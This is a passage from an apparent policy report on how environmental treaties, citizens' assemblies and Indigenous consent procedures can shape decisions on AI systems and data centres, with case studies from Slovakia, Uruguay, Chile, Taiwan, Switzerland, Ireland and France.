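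The duty to take "due account" is weaker. In a British case, the Committee said that people may propose their own options and that the authority must consider these and give reasons for rejecting them. Its rulings on information are more practical. It found that Spanish authorities broke the Convention by making people travel 30 or 200 kilometres to read thousands of pages on two computers. People had a month to do this and could not copy the files to disc.

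For the projects it covers, the Convention therefore requires suspensive consultation, which some employment laws also require for workers. The Committee confirmed in a case from Kazakhstan that a developer may not start building before the hearing. If a developer does so anyway, only a national court or authority can make it stop.

### What Escazú adds

The Escazú Agreement (text on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties) sets out a similar procedure. Its main addition is protection for people who are in danger because they object.

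| Subject | Aarhus | Escazú |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason (Article 4) | The same, with help for vulnerable groups (Article 5) |
| When people participate | Early, when all options are open (Article 6(4)) | From the early stages (Article 7(4)) |
| Effect of their comments | The authority takes due account of the outcome (Article 6(8)) | The authority gives the outcome due consideration (Article 7(7)) |
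| Reasons | Published with the decision (Article 6(9)) | The same, including how the authority considered the comments (Article 7(8)) |
| Courts | Effective remedies, including injunctions where appropriate (Article 9) | Interim measures to prevent or halt damage, among other remedies (Article 8) |
| People who object | The state may not penalise, persecute or harass them (Article 3(8)) | The state must also prevent, investigate and punish attacks on them (Article 9) |

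The last row matters because a right to comment is of little use to people who expect to be attacked for using it. Aarhus mainly restrains the state, whereas Escazú also requires the state to act against private attackers. *Escazú Agreement*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the agreement as the first treaty with provisions on environmental defenders. ECLAC, the UN regional commission that serves as the treaty's secretariat, lists a regional action plan for defenders, a working group and a forum among the means of implementing those provisions.

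Article 8 of Escazú also requires states to adopt measures, where appropriate, to help people produce evidence of environmental damage, which can include shifting the burden of proof. People living near a data centre rarely have their own model of the local aquifer, so a rule requiring the developer to prove that its wells are harmless could decide a case.

By the end of 2024, seventeen countries had joined the Escazú Agreement: Antigua and Barbuda, Argentina, Belize, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Dominica, Ecuador, Grenada, Guyana, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Uruguay. The UN's treaty database lists any that have joined since. Brazil had signed the agreement but not ratified it, so the treaty was of limited help to the Anacé, an Indigenous people who complained to the federal authorities in 2025 about a planned TikTok data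 centre.

### Which AI deployments trigger these duties

Annex I of the Aarhus Convention lists the activities that always require public participation. It includes nuclear power stations, refineries and large landfills, but not data centres. A data centre can still qualify because of the equipment it contains, most likely its backup power supply.

The annex covers combustion plants with a heat input of 50 megawatts (MW) or more. An engine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity reaches that threshold at an output of 20 MW. Mongabay (2026), citing the International Energy Agency, puts a conventional data centre's power demand at 10 to 25 MW and a large AI data centre's at 100 MW or more. Diesel generators able to carry a 100 MW load would have a heat input of about 250 MW, five times the threshold, if the authority counts standby engines and adds them together. Most conventional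 data centres would be near or below the threshold.

Fuel and water are much less likely to bring a data centre within the annex. *Proyecto "Cerrillos Data Center" de Google con el Segundo Tribunal Ambiental* (2024), from the Chilean university UDD, describes plans for a Google site in Santiago with two data-centre buildings, cooling towers, a substation and 871 tonnes of diesel. The annex's threshold for storing petroleum products is 200,000 tonnes. Its threshold for groundwater is 10 million cubic metres a year, and the 7.6 million litres a day that Google once planned to use in Uruguay equal about 2.8 million cubic metres a year. Both projects are outside the Aarhus region, but they show that a data centre can alarm a whole city while staying well below the treaty's thresholds.

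Aarhus can also cover data centres in two other ways. Its annex includes any activity for which national law requires an environmental impact assessment with public participation, so a country can include data centres by adding them to its own list. Article 6(1)(b) extends the duties to unlisted activities that may significantly affect the environment, though each state decides which ones do. Escazú has no equivalent list of industries. Its participation duties apply to projects that have or may have a significant environmental impact, which again leaves much to national law.

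A government's plan for where to put data centres might trigger the duties before any company applies. Article 7 of Aarhus requires public participation in plans and programmes relating to the environment, and the Committee has applied it to national renewable energy plans. Residents who want to debate whether their region should host data centres at all may do better at that stage than at a hearing on one building.

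These requirements usually do not apply to an AI system without a building of its own. Croydon's police could put up facial recognition cameras without an environmental permit, and a welfare agency can install fraud-detection software without one. The treaties do not cover the main risks of either system, which are to liberty and income. Even when a data centre has gone through the full procedure, its permit concerns noise, water and emissions. The owner can replace the model running inside with a far more dangerous one without anyone having to consult the neighbours again, as long as the building's environmental effects stay the same.

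The right to information goes a little further, because Aarhus defines environmental information to include analyses and assumptions used in environmental decision-making. If an agency used an AI model to decide how much water a factory could take, a resident would have a good argument for seeing the assumptions behind the model's output. Seeing them would let the resident criticise the assumptions, but would not give the resident any power over whether the agency uses the model.

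### The Compliance Committee and Slovakia's reactors

The states that had joined Aarhus set up the Compliance Committee in 2002. Members of the public can complain to it directly, which is unusual for an environmental treaty. The Committee examines each complaint and publishes findings. The Meeting of the Parties, where all the member states sit, then decides whether to endorse them. Schneider and Andrusevych regard endorsed findings as legally binding on every member state. But governments can slow this process down. A 2025 Council of the EU paper records a plan to propose postponing decisions on certain findings because governments had too little time to prepare.

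The Committee cannot cancel a permit or close a building site. Its findings also provide little evidence of how often participation changes a decision. Schneider and Andrusevych include only findings that offered a new legal interpretation, and when the Committee finds that a state held its hearing too late, someone still has to follow the case to the end to learn what happened to the project.

The Mochovce case, which has now ended, concerned the third and fourth reactors of a Slovak nuclear plant. Czechoslovak officials issued a construction permit for them in 1986, and work stopped in 1992. In August 2008 the Slovak nuclear regulator, ÚJD, approved changes to the design and work resumed. Greenpeace asked to take part in the proceedings. ÚJD rejected its appeal in April 2009, arguing that officials had already approved the same activity in 1986 and that the changes only made it safer. WISE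 International, an anti-nuclear group, says Greenpeace and three other organisations took the matter to the Slovak courts and the Compliance Committee.

The Committee sided with the campaigners. It accepted that the original permit predated the Convention, but held that the Convention still covered later reconsiderations and updates. Slovakia would have allowed the public to participate once the reactors were ready to operate. The Committee thought that was too late, because after a plant is built, political and commercial pressure makes it unrealistic for an authority to block it over its construction or technology.

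ÚJD asked the Slovak Supreme Court to disregard the findings, arguing that the Committee is not a court and had recommended a review of legislation rather than of particular permits. In June 2013 the judges still ruled 3–0 for Greenpeace. They annulled the April 2009 decision and ordered ÚJD to treat Greenpeace as a party and assess the environmental impact. Their reasoning relies on the Convention, EU law and the Slovak constitution, so it is hard to tell how much the Committee's findings contributed.

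Greenpeace expected construction to stop. The economy ministry saw no reason to halt it, according to The Slovak Spectator's *ÚJD loses permit for Mochovce* (2013). *Greenpeace vs. Mochovce* (The Vienna Review, 2013) quotes an ÚJD representative as saying it was "certainly not going to stop construction works at this point". NEI Magazine (2013) reports that ÚJD reopened the licensing process and promised Greenpeace access to more than 100,000 pages of documents, with comments due by 30 November. ÚJD let construction continue in the meantime, citing the public interest and an "imminent danger of irreparable harm", an argument campaigners normally use to get work stopped.

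The third reactor entered commercial operation in October 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel loading begins at Slovakia's Mochovce 4*, which puts the estimated cost of completing the pair at €6.7 billion. The opposition had gone quiet by the time the fourth was ready, and ÚJD SR's *Commissioning of Unit 4 of the Mochovce 34 NPP has begun* (2026) states that nobody had objected to the commissioning decision by the 24 June deadline. World Nuclear News' *Mochovce 4 connected to the grid* (2026) reports that the reactor began supplying electricity on 15 October 2026.

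Mochovce rates as "unchanged" on the scale used for the police cameras. Greenpeace won before the Committee and in the country's highest ordinary court, yet both reactors are running. They were finished late, but the ruling probably didn't cause the delay, because work never stopped for it. A closer study of the reopened licensing process might show that Greenpeace's comments led to some safety requirement.

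The campaigners had no court order to stop work while the case was pending. The judgment came almost five years after construction resumed, and by then the owner had poured a great deal of concrete. An injunction in 2009 would have made each month of litigation cost the owner money and given it a reason to negotiate. Article 9 requires that courts be able to grant injunctions "as appropriate", which leaves judges free not to grant them.

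The litigation may have changed how ÚJD treats objectors. ÚJD SR's *Decision 140/2019 P* (2022) deals with an appeal by Global 2000, an Austrian environmental group, that did not meet the formal requirements for electronic submissions. The regulator reasoned that requiring a secured electronic signature from a foreign organisation could disproportionately restrict its Aarhus rights, so it considered the appeal. It then confirmed its own authorisation.

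### Google's water figures in Uruguay

Google planned a data centre in Canelones, near Montevideo, that would have used water to cool its servers. In 2023 a drought became so severe that the authorities added salty water to the capital's drinking supply. Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, took legal action to obtain the environment ministry's figures for the project. The figures showed that the centre would use 7.6 million litres a day, the amount 55,000 people use at home, according to a July 2023 *Guardian* article.

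The legal action produced a disclosure but did not suspend anything. The redesign came separately. In BNamericas' *Google reportedly reformulating Uruguay datacenter plans*, the environment minister says that Google withdrew the original project to prepare a much smaller one. One of the people pressing the ministry told La Mañana, a Uruguayan newspaper, that the change from water to air cooling had already been made, and complained that the ministry had not been asking for the information that members of the public were obtaining through access requests. Google's *Canelones, Uruguay* page lists the site as "in development".

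The outcome counts as "redesigned" if Google would otherwise have kept its original plan, and the government was divided over whether it would have. Headlines in El Observador report that the industry ministry contradicted the environment ministry, and attribute the changes to Google's global plans rather than to politics in Uruguay. That explanation has some support, since Google had proposed the same switch to air cooling in Santiago in February 2022. But if the company had already decided to abandon water cooling everywhere, it is odd that the figures for Canelones still assumed it when they became public. A Google design document from before the disclosure would help to show why the plan changed.

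Protest during a drought probably did more than any legal duty to bring about the redesign. The figures made the protest more effective, because it is hard to object to a quantity nobody will reveal. Escazú was in force in Uruguay by then, but a 2008 national law also lets people go to court when an authority refuses them information, so Pena could have obtained the figures without the treaty.

### Google's permit in Santiago

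Google received a permit in early 2020 for its $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. The company held rights to pump water there from three wells in the Santiago Central Aquifer. In April, an opponent asked Chile's environmental assessment service to annul the permit, and the service refused in October. Fourteen residents and the municipality then brought claims before the Second Environmental Court.

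The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental's judgment, *Sentencia R 271-2020* (2024), records that on 16 February 2022, while those claims were pending, Google submitted a plan to replace the water-cooled towers with air-cooled equipment. Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos (Google data center) v. Evaluation Commission* reports that the municipality and thirteen of the residents withdrew because Google had publicly declared that it would no longer cool its servers with water. One resident continued the case.

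That resident won in February 2024. La Tercera (2024) reports that the tribunal found the assessment service had poorly evaluated the effects on the aquifer. The judges sent the assessment back to an earlier stage, requiring the service to request more information and Google to account for climate change. Mongabay describes this as a suspension of construction, but Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) calls it a partial reversal of the permit. The tribunal did not forbid the data centre, and Google could have revised its application and continued.

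In September 2024, more than four years after getting its permit, Google went further and said it would redo the project, according to Reuters' *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one* (2024). CBS News quotes the company's statement that "a new process will start from scratch", with a different cooling system.

The case is graded "redesigned". The switch to air cooling came two years before the judgment, so the tribunal did not order it. The likelier causes are local opposition and the pending claims, which gave Google a reason to satisfy the municipality. The judgment probably did lead Google to give up its permit and start again, since most of the opponents had dropped out by then and the company had little other reason to do so. In both stages the legal pressure came from Chile's own rules on environmental assessment. Escazú took effect in Chile only in September 2022,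 after the permit, the claims and the new cooling plan, so at most it influenced the judgment.

The one resident who continued had no veto but could still undo a settlement that satisfied everyone else. Individual access to a court can create a holdout much as an individual veto can. But this resident had to show that the assessment was defective, whereas someone with a veto can refuse for any reason.

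By contrast, residents lost a more recent case in Santiago, when Escazú was already in force. Reuters' *Amazon's Chile data center moves ahead after residents lose environmental challenge* (2026) reports that residents and environmental groups tried to block a large Amazon complex on the city's northern outskirts, arguing that the permit ignored a high-voltage power line the site would need. A court rejected their appeals, and the project is "unchanged" so far.

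Google's opponents had challenged the assessment of wells included in its application, while Amazon's opponents challenged the omission of a power line from its application. If courts accept that distinction, a developer can leave the most unpopular part of a project for a later application. Residents may well get a hearing on the power line when someone applies to build it, but by then the data centre could be finished and have no electricity. That would put the authority under the same kind of pressure to approve that the Compliance Committee warned about at Mochovce.

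## Using a citizens' assembly on AI

A citizens' assembly can consider any AI system, including the many that the Aarhus and Escazú duties do not cover, because its scope depends only on the question the organisers ask. The effect of its recommendations depends largely on what the commissioning body has promised to do with them.

### From the question to the vote

Whoever writes the question has much control over the answer. Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked residents in 2026 how the county should use AI, which encourages them to propose conditions on its use more than to reject it. Taiwan's digital ministry went further in 2024 by giving people a list of policy options to discuss. In French-speaking Switzerland, the organisers set only the topic, and the participants decided which issues to work on.

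The Swiss assembly is the best documented of the three. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran it with the University of Geneva over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the 40 participants were recruited. The Federal Statistical Office picked 7,000 addresses at random, 734 people answered a survey about AI, and 177 of them were willing to take part for four days. Compared with everyone who answered, these volunteers were more likely to have a degree (49 percent against 44) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (7 percent against 11).

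The organisers corrected for this with a weighted draw, which gives people from under-represented groups a better chance of selection. About 28 percent of the volunteers without a degree ended up in the assembly, compared with 17 percent of those with one. The draw could correct only for the traits they weighted, such as age, sex, education and politics, so people who worried about AI could still have been over-represented if they were keener to volunteer.

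On the first day, participants agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, and questioned two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day, they heard from more experts and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the third, they narrowed these to five issues and set objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals in small groups, debated them together and voted on which to keep. The organisers count 20 proposals, but the English version of the final list has only 19. The proposals include a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a right for authors to stop AI from using their work.

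The voting threshold affects which kinds of proposals pass. In an assembly of 40, a simple majority needs 21 votes and an 80 percent threshold needs 32. Officials can easily dismiss a recommendation that passed 21–19, but a high threshold tends to remove contentious proposals, which may be the ones that would constrain somebody. The 40 residents in Snohomish County's assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals "with strong consensus", according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, so at least 16 failed.

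The commissioning body should say before the first meeting what it will do with the assembly's recommendations. It could promise to publish them, to answer each one with reasons by a fixed date, to put them to a vote, or to adopt them. Only a promise to adopt them gives up the body's power to decide. A promise to answer with reasons by a fixed date is the weakest of the four that would make it embarrassing for the body not to respond.

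### What followed in Switzerland, Snohomish County and Belgium

The Swiss organisers could not promise much, because a university has no power over federal law. The EPFL AI Center calls the proposals "a working basis" for academic, institutional and political reflection, and says it will publicise them and explore how future debates might use them. The Swiss government did not commission the assembly and does not have to respond to it. If the government creates an AI office, that would not by itself show that the assembly was responsible, because 70 percent of respondents in the survey beforehand already wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly.

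Snohomish County is better placed to act, since it asked about its own use of AI. It took up the question after a local radio station reported that some local governments in Washington were using AI without clear policies. New America says the residents spent more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each, over three weekends and discussed topics ranging from biased outputs to the environmental footprint of data centres. It reports their votes but no later decision by the county, so the case has no grade yet. If the county dropped a tool it had planned to buy, that would be good evidence of constraint, but a new policy describing what staff already do would not.

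Belgium ran a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty residents drawn by lot met over three weekends, and the government wanted their views to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years. Negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament had already agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023, so the panel met too late to change the law's substance. Its effect on the EU's later priorities is hard to trace, because a statement of priorities is so general that almost any recommendation will resemble some part of it.

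### Taiwan's assembly and the law on online fraud

Taiwan is the most important case because a law binding large platforms came less than four months after its assembly. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, presents the assembly as a response to deepfake scam advertisements. In Tang's account, the government texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people, who sat at tables of ten and each had to convince the other nine before an idea could advance.

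The official record, *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four questions for the online event on 23 March 2024, none of them specifically about fraud. One was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. The others were about how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, help users maintain it, and raise standards.

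The event was a deliberative poll, in which participants answered the same survey before and after their discussions. The table uses results from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The ministry gives the later figure and the change, so the earlier figure is calculated by subtracting the change from the later figure.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
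|---|---|---|
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

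Nearly nine in ten participants supported fines before the discussion, and slightly fewer did afterwards. This result might encourage a minister who wanted to fine platforms, but an ordinary poll would have been almost as encouraging. Deliberation made a large difference only to the proposal on algorithms, where participants' support fell by more than a quarter.

The participants matched the wider population only on the traits the organisers balanced, although Tang describes them as statistically the same. About 88 percent had a college degree or higher, and 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54 percent of Taiwan's workforce. The ministry weighted the results by age, sex and region, but not by education.

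The campaign against online fraud was also well under way before the assembly met.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | The cabinet issues anti-fraud guidelines, which it updates in May 2023 |
| Autumn 2023 | Police start enforcing a 24-hour deadline for platforms to remove scam investment advertisements |
| 7 March 2024 | Tang tells legislators that the digital ministry will take over regulation of large advertising platforms |
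| 23 March 2024 | The assembly meets |
| 17 April 2024 | Technology companies discuss the participants' opinions |
| 9 May 2024 | The cabinet approves an anti-fraud bill |
| 12 July 2024 | The legislature passes it |

The guidelines appear in the Ministry of Justice's account of the government's anti-fraud work. Taipei Times (2023) reports a fine of NT$120,000 (about $3,700) for platforms that missed the 24-hour deadline, and NT$600,000 for each violation after the fifth. According to Taipei Times (2024), an opposition legislator told Tang in the March meeting that fraud cases had risen from 29,500 to about 38,000 in a year. The government therefore had a strong reason to act whatever the assembly concluded.

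The bill went much further than the earlier rule. According to Chin's *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*, it raised the fines to between NT$2.5 million and NT$25 million, required foreign platforms to have a legal representative in Taiwan, and allowed the authorities to block them for severe breaches. Chin's report does not mention the assembly. The digital ministry claims only that the opinions of the public and the companies "correspond to" the bill. Liu's (2024) *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, a case record on Participedia, lists the type of change as changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour.

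The assembly could still have influenced part of the bill. One clause requires advertisements to disclose deepfake images of people, which is similar to the labelling participants supported. The cabinet approved the bill 47 days after the assembly, which is enough time to add a clause but very little to design a whole law. A draft from before 23 March that lacked the clause would be good evidence that the assembly made a difference, and one that already contained it would be almost conclusive evidence that it didn't.

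The law has constrained the platforms, though slowly. The Ministry of Digital Affairs applied it to Google, YouTube, Line, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which must now verify their advertisers' identities. Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025, but Taiwan News reports that the police complained of an "endless loop" in which Meta, Facebook's owner, acted only after they had notified it. The ministry had not fined Meta by then, but it fined the company NT$1 million in May and NT$15 million (about $500,000) in June for failing to disclose who had paid for advertisements, according to Taipei Times (2025). In August it fined Meta another NT$2.5 million for taking more than 24 hours to remove false advertisements, Taipei Times reports.

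The platforms' conduct therefore counts as "redesigned", but most of the credit belongs to the legislature and to a government already under pressure over fraud. The available evidence does not show that the assembly caused the law.

### Two assemblies tied to a decision

Ireland's assembly on abortion had a much clearer path from recommendation to decision. In 2016 the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, set up the assembly with 99 citizens and a Supreme Court judge as chair. Under the founding resolution, the assembly's report went to a parliamentary committee, and the government had to respond to every recommendation and give a timetable for any referendum it accepted.

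The assembly considered the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave a foetus the same right to life as its mother. In April 2017, 64 percent of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason, a more liberal position than many politicians had expected. That December, the parliamentary committee recommended repealing the amendment, and 66.4 percent of voters agreed in May 2018. Campaigners had been pressing for repeal for years, so a referendum might well have happened anyway, but the assembly probably brought it forward and made it easier for cautious politicians to support a liberal law.

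Voters can also reject proposals that come out of an assembly. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily defeated two constitutional amendments that grew out of a later assembly, on gender equality, after the government had changed the proposed wording.

If the Oireachtas takes up the proposal for an Irish assembly on AI, it should not copy the abortion model exactly. Ireland uses referendums to change its constitution, but most AI rules would be ordinary legislation, and EU law already settles many of them. It would be more useful to promise a parliamentary vote on each recommendation within a fixed time.

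French President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. The citizens made 149 proposals in June 2020, and Macron rejected three almost immediately, including a lower speed limit on motorways. In 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had adopted about a tenth of the proposals unaltered and rejected more than half. The government's count of adopted proposals was far higher because it included those adopted in part.

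Domestic flights show why the counts differ. The citizens wanted to end flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the law banned them only where the train takes less than two and a half. Airlines lost some routes they would otherwise have kept, so the convention probably constrained them, but much less than its members intended. On average, the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken account of their proposals.

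Ireland's assembly addressed a question that a referendum could answer, under a procedure that parliament had set in advance. France's convention produced a long list of proposals, and the president who made the promise could not bind parliament. The AI assemblies in Switzerland and Snohomish County, which produced 20 and 35 proposals, look more like the French case. A government given a long list can adopt the easiest proposals and still report that it adopted many. A commissioning body that wants to be held to its promise would do better to ask one question, such as whether the county may use AI to screen benefit claims.

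### When the company runs the exercise

AI companies have consulted far more people than any of these governments. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, summarises their efforts. Landemore advised one of them, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, which funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public views. In 2022, Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It then held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants.

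Anthropic went furthest in using the answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans and train a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which Landemore says a small internal team wrote with help from the model and some outside experts. The public had no part in it, although the company had interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes for AI in 2025.

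In each of these exercises, the company alone could refuse the result. Participants could not delay a release, and no outside body could demand reasons. The disability principle is a small redesign at most, and it counts as a constraint only if Anthropic would otherwise have resisted it. The exercises show that companies can consult very large numbers of people, which makes it harder for them to claim that asking the public is impractical.

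### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Landemore and Tang (2026), *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that an assembly help with a much larger decision, how fast frontier AI should advance. The proposal came after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for a slower pace. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already argued for choosing citizens at random. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because each fears that its rivals will carry on. The United States and China have the same fear about each other, and American companies use China as a reason to avoid binding rules at home.

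Landemore and Tang think the problem resembles a stag hunt, a game theory scenario based on a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will settle for a hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

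An assembly could help with a stag hunt but not with a prisoner's dilemma. This table uses invented numbers for what one AI company gains.

| | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 5 | 0 |
| The company races, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| The company races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. In the stag hunt, slowing down is worth 5p and racing is worth 3, so the company should slow down if p is above 0.6. Making the rival more trustworthy can therefore change the decision. Cooperation is harder with more rivals. If five rivals must all slow down and each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is only 59 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 6p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 3p. This exceeds 5p for every possible p, so the company would race even if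 it fully trusted the rival to slow down.

Whether companies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they value a lead. Landemore and Tang value a shared slowdown more than a temporary lead because the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A company or government that thinks the danger is small, or that expects a lead to bring lasting dominance, is in a prisoner's dilemma.

If it is a stag hunt, Landemore and Tang say, the players need verification and a witness they all find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds will not reassure a rival government. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

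In an August 2026 article, Landemore proposes a different plan for a related question, what AI should be for. Companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft and would preferably be convened by the UN. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance, wants something similar to this last stage.

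### Competence, organisers, mandate and enforcement

An obvious objection to both plans is that ordinary people may be unable to judge frontier AI. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. However, they are too slow and lack the expertise to diagnose a technical incident, and the information they would need could be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand. Under this division of tasks, evaluators in Landemore and Tang's proposal would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the assembly would decide what chance is tolerable. This is workable, but the assembly would depend heavily on the evaluators' estimates.

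Organisers can also influence the result without intending to. In Switzerland, Salathé gave the opening presentation and spoke again the next day, and the assembly later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. The proposal may not reflect the organisers' influence, since 57 percent of people in the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But participants cannot easily judge a programme's neutrality when they do not know which speakers the organisers left out.

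The problem would be worse for a global assembly, which few organisations could afford to repeat. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* expects that, by default, AI safety would not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. That gives people who worry about catastrophe a motive to steer the agenda. It also warns that a global assembly might overlook a risk and that governments would later treat the assembly's verdict as final. Letting rival groups choose some of the experts would help keep any one group from steering the agenda, and a fixed date for a second assembly would help keep the first verdict from being treated as final.

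In Landemore's August plan, the AI companies would be the organisers. Landemore acknowledges this weakness, citing an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models often hold more extreme values than the average person in any of the 88 countries surveyed. Landemore suggests using several companies' models, so that there is a record of where the models disagree, and having people correct the draft later. Even so, a small number of companies would control the first draft, which often determines what people later argue about. An assembly independent of the companies, which Landemore and Tang called for in September, would avoid this problem but lose the companies' reach.

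A citizens' assembly also has to justify its authority, because nobody elects its members. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected OpenAI's chief executive to decide how much harm the world should accept in exchange for AI's benefits, and cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Assembly members' claim to speak for the public rests on resembling it and having had time to think. Landemore responds to doubts about representation by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the correction took more than a century in some countries and Landemore's plan assumes there is little time.

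A global assembly would also need members from China who could speak freely, or including them would not make the assembly credible to anyone else. The Chinese government could prevent this by vetting them or by refusing to let the organisers recruit in China. The organisers could recruit Chinese citizens abroad instead, but that would give the government a good excuse to ignore the outcome.

Enforcement is the weakest part. Landemore compares the planned constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. A country or company that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to preferential deals for chips and computing power. These penalties would work best against those who depend on others for chips, but the leading American companies, whose pace matters most, already have most of the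 computing power they would lose access to. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes essays by Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, who warn that online participation can engage people without giving them influence unless an institution commits to the result.

Governments could supply that commitment if they had the power to block frontier models and agreed to consult the assembly before using it. Anthropic and OpenAI could also make a smaller commitment now, by each signing a contract not to train a model beyond a stated level of capability until the assembly had considered the evaluators' report and the company had answered it in public. Under this suspensive consultation, the company would still make the final decision, and a rival could easily see if it missed a step.

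## Asking for Indigenous consent: the steps, and whether a refusal binds

The organisers of a citizens' assembly have to create a group that can speak for the public, but an Indigenous people usually already has its own institutions. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) requires a state to seek agreement through those institutions. International standards are fairly clear about how the state should ask, but much less clear about what happens if the people refuse.

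### What each word requires

*Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, gives a detailed official account of seeking Indigenous consent. If a company wants to build a data centre on land where an Indigenous people grazes its herds, for example, the process can fail because consent was not given freely, was not sought beforehand, or was not informed.

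| Word | What it requires | How the company or the state could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Free | People decide without threats or manipulation, through representatives they choose | Officials hint that the local clinic will lose its funding if people refuse |
| Prior | Talks start while the project is still at the design stage, and people have time to decide | The company has already signed a contract for the electricity |
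| Informed | People get accurate information that they can understand, including the possible harms | The company gives average water use, but the herders need to know about use in a drought |
| Consent | The people explicitly state their agreement | The company counts attendance at a meeting as agreement |

The requirement that consent be informed is particularly hard to meet for an AI system, because the deployer may not know how the system will behave. OpenAI did not foresee the faults in its GPT-4o update, so it could not have disclosed them beforehand. An Indigenous people asked to accept such a system could reasonably agree only to a short trial.

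### From identifying the people to recording the answer

The Expert Mechanism does not prescribe a single procedure, since it wants each people to use its own. Its requirements still suggest an order.

1. The state identifies every people whose rights the project could affect, and asks each of them who represents it.
2. The state and the people agree on how the talks will run. The people explains how it will make its decision, including how much support counts as consent.
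3. The people gets independent legal and technical advice, with funding that does not let the state control the advisers.
4. Impartial assessors study the environmental, social, cultural and human rights effects, and the people takes part in the study.
5. The two sides negotiate. The people may propose changes or a different project altogether.
6. The people decides by its own procedures.
7. The two sides record the answer. A written agreement covers the project's duration and likely effects, compensation, shared benefits and how to settle disputes.
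8. If the people agreed, both sides monitor the project and return for fresh consent at the stages they have set.

Mistakes in the first steps can invalidate all the later ones. Colonial governments weakened or replaced many Indigenous institutions, so two bodies may both claim to speak for one people, and a company has an incentive to deal with the friendlier one. It also matters who writes the procedure. High Country News (2025) reports that the Maya of Belize wrote their own consent protocol in 2014. According to Cristina Coc of the Maya Leaders Alliance, the state then tried, without consulting the Maya, to file a different protocol with the courts that required only consultation.

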